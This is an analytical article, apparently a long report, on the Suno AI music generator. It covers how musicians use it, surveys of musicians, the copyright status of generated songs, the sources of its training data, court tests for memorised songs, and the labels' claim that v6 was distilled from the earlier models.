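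A fair test, which Suno could easily run in some form, would take people who don't play an instrument, give some of them Suno and others a simple keyboard or a loop-making app, and ask them months later whether they still make music and how they feel about it.

Wang, the Stanford music teacher who criticised Shulman's podcast remark, doubts that the feeling would be the same. Wang co-founded a company that makes music apps, so this isn't an objection to easy music-making in general. Wang points out that hikers put up with blisters and mosquitoes, and that nobody thinks a helicopter to the summit would improve the hike. Wang also uses Shulman's favourite comparison, to video games, against him, saying that prompting is like handing someone else the controller in a difficult game and calling out suggestions from the couch. Wang concedes that this might be enjoyable, but says it is a different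 experience from playing.

That concession matters because Shulman only needs the experience to be enjoyable. Wang disputes Shulman's stronger claim, that using Suno gives people the feeling of making music. Shulman told Huang that some of his fondest memories are of making music with friends, and that band practice was a lot of fun. But band practice involves much of the effort that Suno removes.

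### What working musicians do with it

Musicians seem to use Suno and its rivals mainly as a source of ideas. Ali Gatie, who uses Suno for demos, told Axios that he tried it out of curiosity several years ago, wasn't impressed, and came back once it had improved. *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025) found that 16 of what appear to have been 17 producers would use generated music while looking for ideas, while only three would use it for direct listening. *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examined about 300 musical works made with AI, found that most of the artists used it for co-composition or sound design and kept creative control.

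Shulman's favourite example is more ambitious. A poet who performs as Xania Monet spent a decade writing poems, turned them into songs with Suno and found a new audience. Shulman called the songs extremely personal, which is easy to accept if the words are the poet's own.

Larger surveys give a better idea of how typical such cases are, but many of the organisations behind them have something to gain. LANDR, which sells automated mastering, questioned its own community for *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025). Moises, whose app separates recordings into their parts, paid the research firm Water & Music for *Tools, not tricks* (2026) and supplied about 80% of the respondents from its own users. Sonarworks, which sells an AI voice tool, commissioned the survey of producers that Inglis describes in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, an article for the magazine Sound On Sound.

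On the other side, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) reports the results of a member survey by PRS for Music, a British collecting society that campaigns for stronger copyright protection. The European Research Council, the funder with the least at stake, paid for the research in *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era* (de Rijk and Prey, 2026).

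| Survey | Who answered | What they said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| LANDR | 1,241 music makers, autumn 2025 | 87% use AI somewhere in their work; 29% use song generators |
| Moises | 1,525 musicians, late 2025 | 67% used AI in the past year; 24% of those generate full songs |
| Inglis | Almost 1,200, mostly experienced professionals | About 20% use AI regularly; about 20% feel positive about it |
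| Moore | More than 2,630 PRS members | 79% worry about competition from AI music |
| de Rijk and Prey | 27 musicians in five countries, interviewed in November 2025 | Generally cautious but not alarmed |

The headline figures for AI use include a lot of routine work. In the Moises survey, 71% of AI users separated recordings into vocals, drums and other parts, nearly three times the share who generated full songs. About 16% of all respondents generated full songs. Membership surveys by rights societies, which don't recruit through an AI product, found lower use of AI of any kind. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) gives 38% in Australia and New Zealand, 47% in Finland and 34% in Spain.

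These numbers don't support Shulman's remark that "everybody is on it and nobody wants to talk about it". Even among customers of AI companies, most musicians weren't using song generators in late 2025, though use has probably grown since. In the Sound On Sound survey, only 6% said they would prefer to conceal their use of AI. Shulman was describing his own circle, and he may still be right about the hit songwriters he meets, whom a general survey would hardly pick up.

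Surveys conflict on which age group of musicians has taken up AI most. Ditto Music (2026), a distributor, surveyed independent artists and found that those over 55 were leading its adoption. A 2024 survey for the German and French collecting societies, which Casini and colleagues cite, found that 51% of members under 35 used it, against 35% overall.

The Moises survey produced the most positive result on income. Of 983 respondents who earn money from music, 26% said AI had increased their income, under 4% said it had reduced it and 56% saw no change. But the survey asked about the effect of AI as an industry-wide trend, so the answers are impressions rather than financial records. Musicians usually know when a tool has saved them a studio bill, but they are much less likely to know that a client used a generated track instead of hiring them.

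In the PRS survey, 76% agreed that AI has the potential to harm creators' livelihoods. That is about future harm, so both surveys' findings could be true. Some of the fear is about opportunity as much as money. A South Korean singer-songwriter told de Rijk and Prey that with AI doing months of work in a second, "there is no room for me as an artist". Most of the other interviewees thought AI posed little threat to them because it lacks authenticity and emotional expression and can't perform live.

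Musicians' incomes were low in any case. Ditto's survey found that 74% of independent musicians earned under $1,000 in 2025 (Houghton, 2026, *74% Of Musicians Earned Under $1K, 82% Can't Afford to Tour*). De Rijk and Prey surveyed 1,198 musicians in March 2025 and found that 55% had earned nothing or less than €1,000 from music in the previous year. Neither figure shows an effect of AI, but both show that many people already do the hard work of making music for very little money. This supports Shulman's belief that creating is its own reward and undermines his old remark that most of making music isn't enjoyable.

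### Choosing and making

Bob Sturm, one of the KTH researchers, made an album by feeding spam emails to Suno and Udio and was not sure how much of it was his. In *I made this (sort of)* (Sturm, 2025), he compares a person who writes a prompt to someone ordering food at a restaurant, who is hardly the chef. Shulman compares the user to a home cook instead, and which comparison fits depends on what the user does after writing the prompt.

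Sturm distinguishes four ways of working. Writing a prompt gives only a weak claim to authorship, however many attempts it takes, because anyone can copy the prompt and get much the same kind of song. Choosing among the results makes a person an editor, like someone compiling a mixtape. Performing a generated song, or composing something new from it, can make a person an author. Cutting up and recombining the audio can too, if it transforms the material enough. One track on Sturm's album combines samples from 15 generated pieces, while others are almost untouched, and he felt like a fraud about much of the album. He felt more comfortable claiming authorship of music videos he had built around generated songs, because his own contribution was clear.

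Defenders of AI music usually reply that people said the same about earlier tools. *How AI Is Changing the Music Industry* (Spredemann, 2026) begins with a music executive who remembers people insisting that drum machines went too far. Shulman's example is the laptop, which let 13-year-olds make beats in their bedrooms. He told Huang that this led to more bad music, but also to more great music and new kinds of stars. The composer John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that machines such as the player piano would make children "indifferent to practice", but Scientific American notes that young musicians including Duke Ellington and Fats Waller practised with them.

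The history does show that critics are bad at predicting what musicians will do with a machine, and that a tool can remove the need for one skill and leave room for others. Suno also lowers a barrier to making music. In *Don't Believe the AI Lies*, Dalla Riva quotes a Suno employee, Rosie Nguyen, whose parents could not afford instruments, lessons or studio time. As a child, Nguyen wrote songs in a diary and sang everywhere. Suno could have added instrumental backing to those songs, and few people would deny that she had made them.

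The comparison with a drum machine fails because someone who only selects Suno songs makes far fewer musical decisions. A drum machine plays the pattern its user programs. One bar with 16 steps and three drums has 48 on-off switches, and the user sets every one. Choosing the better of two Suno songs answers one yes-or-no question, and choosing the best of 1,024 answers only ten, because ten such answers are enough to single out one song from 1,024. This count shows how much of a song the model decides when the user only selects, though it is a crude way to measure art, and a well-judged choice can matter more than a dull drum pattern. The player piano is closer to Suno in ease of use, but the people who pedalled one did not claim to have composed the music on the roll.

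Some users cut up the songs they generate and build something else from them, and sampling is a better precedent for that practice. But it is an awkward precedent for Suno, because producers generally have to license the records they sample.

Prompting may still be worthwhile as a pastime. In *The Modern Day Fun Machine*, John Strohm, a former professional musician who now calls himself a hobbyist, likens Suno to a 1970s home organ. He agrees with Shulman that more people should take up music as a hobby, but thinks Suno is designed for "good enough" rather than greatness. Tan (2026), in *Are We All Musicians Now?*, goes further, arguing that Suno allows a new, if contested, form of musicianship. Tan drew on online observation and a partial insider's perspective but did not interview users, so the paper is better read as an argument about what musicianship could mean than as evidence of how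 users see themselves.

### Who owns a generated song

American law draws a similar line, with financial consequences. Copyright protects only what a human being has created. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, with current tools, prompts alone do not give users enough control to qualify as authors. It decides case by case how much human work is enough. Effort alone doesn't count, so 500 attempts at a prompt may get no more protection than one.

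Suppose a subscriber types a one-line request for a road-trip song, listens to the two versions Suno generates and keeps the better one. Because Suno's software produced the words, the music and the performance, there is probably no copyright in the composition or the sound recording. If a stranger copies the song and uploads it, the subscriber probably can't sue for infringement.

Now suppose the subscriber writes the lyrics, has Suno set them to music and exports the separate parts. They then replace the generated vocal with their own singing, cut the second verse in half and move the guitar riff to the opening. The subscriber owns the lyrics, so anyone who copies them needs permission. The recorded singing is a human performance and can be protected too. The subscriber's arrangement of the parts may also be protected if it is creative enough. The melody remains unprotected if Suno generated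 it, as do the generated drums, and anyone could reuse either. If the subscriber had hummed the tune into a voice memo first, they would own the melody as well.

A user who asks v6 in plain words for a gospel choir in the chorus is writing another prompt, which may add little to a claim of authorship. Cutting and rearranging the audio by hand in Suno's Studio probably adds more. Plain-language editing is the feature that makes v6 easiest to use, but it may be the least helpful one for users who want to own the result.

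A paid plan doesn't solve this. Suno's terms assign its rights in the output to paying subscribers, but the company makes no promise "that any copyright will vest in any Output", as Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don’t Grant Copyright* (2026) quotes them. The subscriber gets Suno's permission to sell the song and whatever rights Suno had in it, which may be none. Suno can't create a copyright by contract, because a contract binds only the two parties, while copyright is a right against everyone else.

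Hunter Hillman, who wrote the article and works for another AI company, reports that Suno removed the word "ownership" from its description of subscribers' rights after the Warner settlement. He concludes that Suno remains the author of every song it generates. That seems wrong, at least under American law. A company can own the copyright in what its employees create, but no employee created the road-trip song, so Suno doesn't become its author if the subscriber isn't.

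This hardly matters for a birthday song, which nobody is likely to steal. But it is a serious problem for professionals, because a label or film company usually pays for the right to stop others from using a song. Using the generated version only as a demo, as Gatie does, reduces the problem, but others may still be free to use any Suno-generated melody that remains in the final recording.

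## Where the earlier models' training music came from

Suno has not published a list of the recordings used to train its earlier models. The most reliable evidence is in its own court filings, since a defendant has little reason to falsely admit something damaging. Leaked source code lists further sources, and the companies suing Suno allege that it used others. The Atlantic published the search tool that most alarmed artists, but it reveals less about Suno than the other evidence does.

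### What Suno has admitted

Suno had said little about its training data when the labels sued it in June 2024. Nieman Lab noted that year that neither Suno nor Udio had published its training datasets, and that both were vague about their sources, as AI companies usually are. In its first answer to the lawsuit, on 1 August, Suno (2024) said it had built its model by showing it tens of millions of recordings. It said these included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on the open Internet", and that it had respected paywalls and password protections. It conceded that the labels' recordings were presumably among them.

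Shulman wrote much the same in a blog post accompanying the filing. He said Suno trained on "medium- and high-quality music we can find on the open internet", some of which the major labels owned (quoted in The Roznama's *AI music startup Suno admits to using copyrighted music*, 2024).

Neither statement named a source. Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. It formally admitted this only on 1 September 2026, eight days before it launched v6, in a court answer that said it had used a program called YT-DLP to get the audio for training (Suno, 2026). It repeated the admission on 20 October in its answer to the labels' second suit, as PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports. In both answers it denied having done anything unlawful.

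Suno has confirmed the scale of the training set and that it included recordings from YouTube, but has not said how many. The labels allege that "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings came from YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* (2025).

They also say they have found 61,026 of their recordings in the training data by audio fingerprinting, which reduces each recording to a compact signature and searches other files for it. This is still a plaintiff's allegation, but it should be fairly easy to test, because Suno has the files and can check the matches. The music company Reservoir sued Suno in October over 1,050 compositions, but its complaint adds less evidence. PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026) notes that the complaint cites Suno's own answer, so it does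 not independently confirm the use of YouTube.

### How stream ripping works

YouTube streams songs to listeners and does not normally offer them as files to keep. Stream ripping means saving them as files anyway. Each video has a page address that viewers see and a hidden address for the recording itself. YouTube generates the hidden address with a frequently changing algorithm known as the "rolling cipher". A ripping program finds this address and downloads the recording. Given a long list of songs, it can do this automatically and build up a huge collection.

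Suno admits using such a program but has not admitted bypassing a digital lock. In its September answer, Suno said it did not know enough to respond to the labels' allegations about what YouTube intended the technology to do. But Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026), in a case brought by the German collecting society GEMA, treats it as a fact that Suno circumvented the rolling cipher to copy the songs at issue. American courts have yet to decide whether Suno's copying was lawful under US law.

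The admission also changes how Suno's 2024 assurance about paywalls reads. Most music on YouTube requires neither payment nor a password, so the assurance could be literally true of everything Suno took from the site. But few people reading about "music files" on the open internet would have pictured recordings that the site only streams.

### What the leaked code adds

In July 2026 a hacker who had breached Suno shared some of its source code, apparently from 2023 and 2024, with the technology news site 404 Media. The site's article *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* lists nine datasets described in comments in the code. The table converts the datasets' hours into numbers of songs, assuming an average length of 3.4 minutes.

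| Dataset named in the code | Hours of audio | Approximate songs |
|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged (apparently YouTube Music) | 152,162 | 2.7 million |
| youtube_music | 113,879 | 2.0 million |
| pond5_music (stock music) | 62,117 | 1.1 million |
| imslp (a library of classical music) | 19,514 | 340,000 |
| genius_hq | 17,615 | 310,000 |
| deezer | 12,287 | 220,000 |
| jamendo | 3,726 | 66,000 |
| Freesound and musescore_lyrics together | 513 | 9,000 |
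| Total | 381,813 | 6.7 million |

The assumed length comes from the code. One file recorded 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music and another listed 113,879 hours, an average of 3.4 minutes per clip if both files describe the same clips. The estimate is rougher for classical works, which often run longer, and for Freesound, which collects sounds more than songs. An average of three minutes would give a total of 7.6 million songs, and four minutes would give 5.7 million. Overlap could change the total more, lowering it to about 4.7 million at 3.4 minutes per song if the larger YouTube dataset contains all of the smaller one.

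All of these estimates are well short of "tens of millions". Twenty million songs of 3.4 minutes would last 1.1 million hours, about three times the leaked total. Suno may have collected more music after those comments were written, or it may have had datasets that the leaked files don't mention. The leak is therefore better evidence of where Suno got its music than of how much it took. About 70% of the listed hours appear to come from YouTube.

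According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*, the code also searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to isolate vocals, and scraped the site using proxies from the company Bright Data. Another part of the code tried to download about a million hours of podcasts, more than twice as much audio as all the music in the table. The podcasts were probably for speech training, since Suno also built a text-to-speech model called Bark.

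Deezer and Pond5 are the hardest sources to reconcile with Suno's statement about paywalls, because both charge for access. The 62,117 hours from Pond5 would be enough for a minute and a half of each of the 2.5 million tracks Pond5 says it has. But 404 Media could not tell from the files exactly how Suno collected music from services other than YouTube, and Suno may have taken free previews. If the Deezer audio consisted of 30-second previews, for example, it would cover about 1.5 million songs rather than 220,000.

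Suno's spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had identified a "limited security incident" in November 2025, and that it "primarily involved outdated source code that is no longer in use". In that statement, the spokesperson did not deny that Suno wrote or ran the code. The code dates from 2023 and 2024, which makes it less relevant to v6 but not to the models in the lawsuits, since one would expect models released in those years to have used code from that time.

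Suno's filings have since confirmed the most important part of the leak, the use of YouTube. A lawsuit filed two weeks before the leak became public partly supports another part. In it, Jamendo, a music-licensing platform in Luxembourg, alleges that Suno trained on a dataset of about 55,600 tracks licensed only for non-commercial academic use. The 3,726 hours in the code would average four minutes per track, a normal length for a song. That is consistent with the allegation, though Jamendo still has to prove its case.

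### The datasets that artists searched

A month before the leak, Alex Reisner reported in the Atlantic article *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* that AI developers were sharing four large music datasets. One has 12 million tracks, another has 9 million, and the other two have more than 100,000 each. Three consist of links to songs on YouTube or Spotify, and developers use automated tools to download the audio. Reisner found the datasets by reading research papers and searching sites where developers share data, and The Atlantic let artists look up their own names.

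The singer SZA found 238 songs listed under her name and was certain that some were unreleased. In posts quoted in Stereogum's *SZA Warns AI Is Exploiting Black Artists, Calls Out Diplo* (2026), she said that AI had trained on the songs and that nothing anyone said could make this acceptable to her. She wrote that she was responding to a post from her niece, the young musician VANS, who said that an unreleased song she had teased was among those taken. SZA also claimed that the producer Diplo had a stake in Suno, but Stereogum could find no documentation of this.

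So many electronic music producers were also posting their results that CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026) compared the trend to Spotify's yearly listening summaries. Backlist's *The Atlantic's searchable Suno and Udio training-data database* (2026) includes a post by another musician, who found 138 of her songs in datasets she described as the ones Suno and Udio had used.

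Reisner had not shown that. He reported that Google and Stability AI had used music from one of the smaller datasets, but that nobody outside the industry knew who had used the others. According to Interspace Music's *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data* (2026), the search page warns that a listed track was not necessarily used for training. The article adds that some songs appear more than once, so SZA's 238 results may represent fewer than 238 songs.

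The largest dataset also almost certainly came too late for Suno's v4 and earlier models. Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared* reports that LAION, a German non-profit, released it in November 2024. Suno released v4 on 19 November that year. Suno could have used the dataset for v4.5 or v5, but there is no evidence that it did.

The artists were probably right about Suno, though the search results don't prove it. If Suno took essentially all the music of reasonable quality that it could find online, its training data very likely included most of SZA's released songs. Suno could have collected unreleased songs only if a copy or a teaser was already online.

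### Patterns or copies

Suno replies that its models learn statistical patterns from publicly accessible recordings and do not store the songs. In its 2024 answer, Suno compared this with how a human musician learns, and gave examples such as the shape of a pop song and how drum beats vary from country to rock to hip-hop. It argued that nobody owns a genre, and that the model is neither a library of recordings nor a machine that stitches samples together. Shulman said in a statement quoted in Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* that the technology was designed "not to memorize and regurgitate pre-existing content".

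This is mostly right as a description of how the models work. The Munich court accepted that Suno's models contain no audio files. But a model that learns to predict music can also learn a particular song well enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Memorisation is more likely when a song appears many times in the training data, as hits do through re-uploads and cover versions. Suno also trained on recordings paired with their titles, genres and lyrics, so typing in the full lyrics of a famous song strongly steers the model towards that song's music.

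The labels tested for this before they sued. They gave Suno the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll, and reported that the result had the chorus's distinctive rhythm and the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". The Atlantic compared another of their examples with Michael Jackson's "Thriller". The prompt for that one included "thriller" and "king of pop" but not Jackson's name.

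Suno replied that Spotify has hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode", so a similar tune doesn't prove that the model learned from Universal's. It added that rhythm and melody mostly belong to the composition, which other companies own. This is a good answer to which recording the model was trained on, but a much weaker one to whether the model can reproduce a song, since it could have learned the tune from a cover version.

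GEMA ran the most detailed tests on public record. Suno could not give the same answer to them, because GEMA represents compositions rather than recordings. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, title and musical style of six songs into v3.5 and v4, without specifying a melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 176 times for Helene Fischer's "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but 14 times for "Daddy Cool", 12 for "Forever Young", 8 for "Rasputin" and 4 for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". At two songs per prompt, this should have produced 676 songs. GEMA gave the court the ones it thought showed the copying most clearly.

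The judgment describes the system as a transformer combined with a diffusion model, which is more detail than Suno has given in public. Repeating the prompt mattered because the same prompt produces a different song each time, so a melody the model has memorised may appear in one attempt and not the next.

Chance is unlikely to explain the matches. Lyrics fix the number of syllables and roughly where the stresses fall, but not the pitches. Even if each of 12 notes had only three plausible pitches, there would be 531,441 possible tunes, and 352 attempts would have less than a 0.1% chance of producing a particular one. Real melodies are more predictable than that, and the judges accepted near matches, so a chance match is more likely than this figure suggests, but it would have to be far more likely to explain all six songs.

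The judges refused Suno's requests for expert evidence, compared the music themselves, and concluded that the models had memorised the songs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that they found differences, such as a minor sixth in place of a major sixth, but thought the originals were still recognisable. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* therefore overstates the similarity when it calls the outputs "indistinguishable" from the originals. Suno can appeal.

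These tests do not measure how often copying happens in ordinary use. GEMA chose both the songs and the best matches, and said other attempts had also produced recognisable versions, so its prompt counts aren't a success rate. Suno blocks prompts that name artists, scans uploaded audio for commercial recordings and calls its safeguards "highly effective", but it gave no figures in its 2024 answer. According to GEMA, the protections Suno described in the German case were not yet in place when GEMA sued in January 2025.

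GEMA also says that users commonly paste in original lyrics. Nobody appears to have published a test that searches a random sample of Suno's output for known melodies. Billboard reported that Suno generates 7 million songs a day. At that rate, even one close copy in 100,000 songs would mean 70 a day.

### Why musicians who use AI still distrust Suno

A producer can happily use AI for demos or for separating a recording into its parts and still object to how Suno got its training music. Suno did not ask the musicians whose work it used. GEMA says it repeatedly asked Suno to license the songs in its case and got no response, so even rights holders willing to make a deal had no chance to set a price or refuse.

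Suno did not pay them either, although Jamendo sells commercial licences for some of the music. Jamendo is seeking at least €17.8 million, or about €320 a track. Gizmodo's *Suno AI Rep Turns the Internet Against Suno AI*, citing Billboard, reports that an alleged pitch deck for investors put Suno's total spending on training data at $2,000. The figure is unconfirmed, but Suno had money to spend, having raised $125 million in 2024.

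The delay in disclosure probably did as much damage. Suno released a test version of its generator in July 2023, admitted using copyrighted music 13 months later, and took more than three years to name YouTube in a public answer. In a statement quoted in Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*, the RIAA complained that Suno and Udio had acknowledged the facts "only when forced by a lawsuit". The RIAA is hardly neutral, but the dates support its complaint. Suno had an understandable legal reason to say little, and other AI companies were just as secretive, but neither fact gives musicians much reason to rely on what Suno says about its data now.

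Individual musicians still have no way to check whether Suno used their songs. California requires AI companies to publish a summary of their training data, but Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* names no record company or website, including YouTube. It describes users' content and licensed music, and says Suno has collected music data since 2023.

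## What v6 was trained on and why the labels still object

Suno hasn't listed the recordings it used to train v6 either, but chief product officer Jack Brody told Music Business Worldwide that the new training data "doesn’t include data from Universal or Sony". Nine days after the launch, both companies sued Suno again, arguing that v6 had learned from Suno's earlier models, which had learned from the companies' recordings.

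### What Suno has said and left out

Brody said Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data than it used for its earlier models. He listed music licensed from partners, user data and, "most importantly", what the team had learned about what users want and how to build such models. Asked how v6 could be Suno's best model without Universal's and Sony's recordings, he said that many of the improvements come from design and tuning on preferences rather than data.

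That is plausible, and files supplied by a label may also be cleaner than audio taken from YouTube. But the answer also helps the labels, because the preferences Suno gathered before v6 were between songs made by its earlier models.

"From scratch" normally means a network's parameters start as random numbers instead of being copied from an older network. The term doesn't describe the training data, and it may not apply to the whole system, because Suno could have kept its codec or a scoring network from an earlier model.

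Brody's phrase about different data is also imprecise. A collection as large as the one Suno has admitted to must have included a great many Warner songs, so the old and new collections almost certainly share songs, even if Warner supplied new files.

Brody's statement about Universal and Sony probably refers to recordings. Warner's performers often sing songs by writers signed to Universal's or Sony's publishing arms, and many hits have several writers with different publishers, so any large set of Warner recordings is likely to contain compositions that Universal or Sony partly controls. The September complaint doesn't cover this because it concerns sound recordings.

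The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* points out that Suno has not said which catalogues it used, how much music came from them or how it trained the models. Brody said Warner decided which music to hand over, which could mean a few thousand tracks or most of its catalogue. Without the amounts, outsiders can't tell whether licensed recordings make up nearly all of v6's training data or a small part of it.

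### Whose music was in v6 at launch

News reports differ on which partners' music Suno used to train v6. Gizmodo reports that Suno used content from Warner, BMG and Believe. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* names the Warner and BMG catalogues, with music from Believe and TuneCore to follow if artists opt in. Axios names only Warner's music, and reports that music from BMG and from participating Believe and TuneCore artists "is now being added".

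The Axios version is probably the most accurate. It fits Suno's statement to Music Business Worldwide that BMG's music had begun to be added, and it separates music already in the model from music still to be added. MusicRadar's version is compatible with it if some BMG recordings had been added by launch day. Gizmodo's is harder to defend, because Believe and TuneCore had said only the day before that music "will be" included.

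Suno can add music to a model only by training it further or by training a new version. The v6 that people use in December may therefore have been trained on more music than the v6 that reviewers tried in September.

Axios reports in its article on Warner's chief executive that Suno agreed in the Warner settlement to build a new model on "fully-licensed material". Brody's list also includes user data, and whether that counts as fully licensed depends on what the data is.

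### What counts as user data

At launch, Suno told Music Business Worldwide that Brody meant preference data, not audio that users had uploaded. That rules out voice memos and other recordings people bring to the service, but it is less clear whether it also rules out the songs Suno generated for them, since users didn't upload those.

Suno described the data more broadly after the labels sued. *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) quotes its statement in German, which lists licensed content, interactions that include the community's "Beiträge und Präferenzsignale" (contributions and preference signals), and the team's accumulated learning. *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (Begeek, 2026) mentions the community's creations and preferences. A Taiwanese report, *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026), mentions only community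 interactions.

All three presumably translate or summarise one English statement. A contribution could be a typed lyric, an uploaded recording or a generated song. But the German and French versions both list something in addition to preferences, which is hard to reconcile with what Suno said at launch.

Schwarzkopp concludes that Suno confirmed training v6 on the outputs of its older models, but the quoted statement doesn't go that far. Schwarzkopp's earlier article, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (2026), provides better evidence. It reports that Shulman said on Billboard's podcast that v6 builds on its predecessors' outputs, experience and user data. If the paraphrase is accurate, it is the closest thing to an admission so far. But a model can build on outputs through people's comparisons of them, without using them as training audio. The same article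 also reports that Suno claims to have trained v6 exclusively on "Partner Data", which contradicts Brody.

Suno's terms of service would allow it to train on generated songs. According to Music Business Worldwide, users grant the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over both what they submit and what Suno generates from it, for purposes that include improving its models. The terms don't show that Suno has trained on these songs. The licence also wouldn't resolve the labels' objection, because users can't give away rights in someone else's recording.

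### The laundering allegation

Universal and Sony filed their complaint in a federal court in Massachusetts on 18 September 2026. They allege that Suno copied their recordings to build its earlier models, then trained v6 on songs those models generated from what they had learned. They call this "Knowledge Distillation", which means training a new model to reproduce an existing one's behaviour. In *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, Campbell (2026) summarises the claim as "a roundabout way" of training on unlicensed music.

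In the English passages that Schwarzkopp quotes from the complaint, the labels deny that v6 is a "fresh start" and call it "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". Schwarzkopp gives the central passage only in German. In it, the labels argue that training a "new" model on an infringing model's results disguises the infringement rather than removing it, by carrying value from the recordings into the models, then into their results, and then into v6. Where the German has "disguises", 葉 uses a Chinese term for laundering.

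The German passage refers to the value of the plaintiffs' "Aussagen" (statements), which is probably a translation of "expression". Copyright protects expression, such as a particular performance or tune, but anyone can use a style or technique. So Suno could have carried a great deal of commercial value from the old models into v6 without carrying over any protected expression.

The number of recordings in the complaint is weak evidence of what v6 was trained on. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the labels list 60,202 recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit* reports that they had already asked in May, over three months before v6 came out, to add a similar number to their first lawsuit. So the figure counts recordings that the labels say went into earlier models. The labels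 argue that v6 inherits the infringement, but there is no public evidence that anyone has found the recordings themselves among v6's files.

Suno called the allegations fundamentally flawed in fact and in law. Its spokesperson said v6 was meant to let more people create new music, not to imitate other people's work. Suno disputed the facts as well as the law, although Schwarzkopp interprets the reply as accepting the conduct and disputing only whether it was illegal. Suno did not say which facts were wrong, and the reported parts of its statement do not make clear whether it trained v6 on generated songs.

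### How an old model could shape a new one

Distillation can pass on knowledge of things absent from the new model's training data. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to imitate a larger one at recognising handwritten digits, after removing every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its tendency to guess 3 too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the larger network assigned to images of other digits, which reflected, for example, how much a particular 8 resembled a 3.

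The labels' theory therefore describes something technically possible. But the small network was trained on the probabilities behind each of its teacher's answers, and a finished song contains much less information about the model that made it. How much v6 could have learned also depends on what Suno passed on to it.

| What Suno could pass to v6 | Amount of information | Public evidence that Suno used it |
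|---|---|---|
| A choice between two songs | At most 1 bit | Suno says it did |
| A written description of 80 characters | About 640 bits, uncompressed | None |
| A three-minute generated song, as codes | About 792,000 bits | Indirect and disputed |
| Engineers' know-how | No audio | Suno says it did |

When a user requests a road-trip song, listens to two versions and keeps one, the choice has two possible outcomes, so recording it takes at most one bit. If Suno could already predict such choices correctly 90% of the time, each would provide only about 0.47 bits of new information on average.

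Version A contains far more information. In the illustrative codec described earlier, a three-minute song becomes 72,000 codes. Each code is one of 2,048 possibilities and takes 11 bits to record, so the song takes 792,000 bits. Suno makes 7 million songs a day, or 3.5 million pairs. Even if users chose between the songs in every pair, a day's choices would take up at most 3.5 million bits, no more than the codes of four or five songs.

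This seems to support Suno's distinction between preferences and audio, but a scoring network has to process both songs to learn why people preferred one over the other. Its scores can then push v6 towards clearer singing or bigger choruses, but they are unlikely to teach it a particular tune.

With direct preference optimisation, the generator itself trains on both songs. Some of A's melody and sound could reach v6 this way, and Suno could still truthfully call the material preference data. Shulman has said that Suno uses reinforcement learning, which suggests a scoring network, but he said so before v6 and Suno hasn't described the new method.

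### Generated songs as training audio

If Suno trained v6 directly on songs from its earlier models, v6 could have learned anything audible in them, including the melody, the arrangement and the character of the voice. It could also have learned any tune that an earlier model had memorised. The Munich court found that v3.5 and v4 had memorised the six songs in GEMA's case.

Suno would have had good reasons to do this. Each generated song comes with its exact lyrics and prompt, and users have already sorted the better ones from the worse. Generated songs may be especially useful for teaching v6 to edit. Training a model on the same song with and without a gospel choir in the chorus helps it learn to add one, and commercial recordings seldom come in such pairs.

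Training on generated songs also carries a technical risk. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs and found that the models gradually lost the rarer features of the original data. The damage was much milder when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round. Suno could therefore have used generated songs alongside Warner's recordings without ruining the model.

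In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that smaller models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style convincingly but gained little of its factual knowledge. That result is disappointing for a chatbot maker, but it might be quite a good one for a music company, whose customers are paying largely for style.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reports a stranger result that is less worrying for Suno. The researchers made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls more, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or closely matched parameters. If Suno really started v6 from fresh random parameters, v6 should have been able to learn from the old songs only what is in their audio and text.

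Nobody has publicly shown that Suno used generated songs as training audio for v6. Shulman's reported remark and the word "contributions" in Suno's statement suggest that it may have, but the company's explanation to Music Business Worldwide suggests that it did not. Suno knows the answer and could easily give it, so its vague wording is some evidence for the labels, though a company in a lawsuit has other reasons to be vague.

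### Descriptions and know-how

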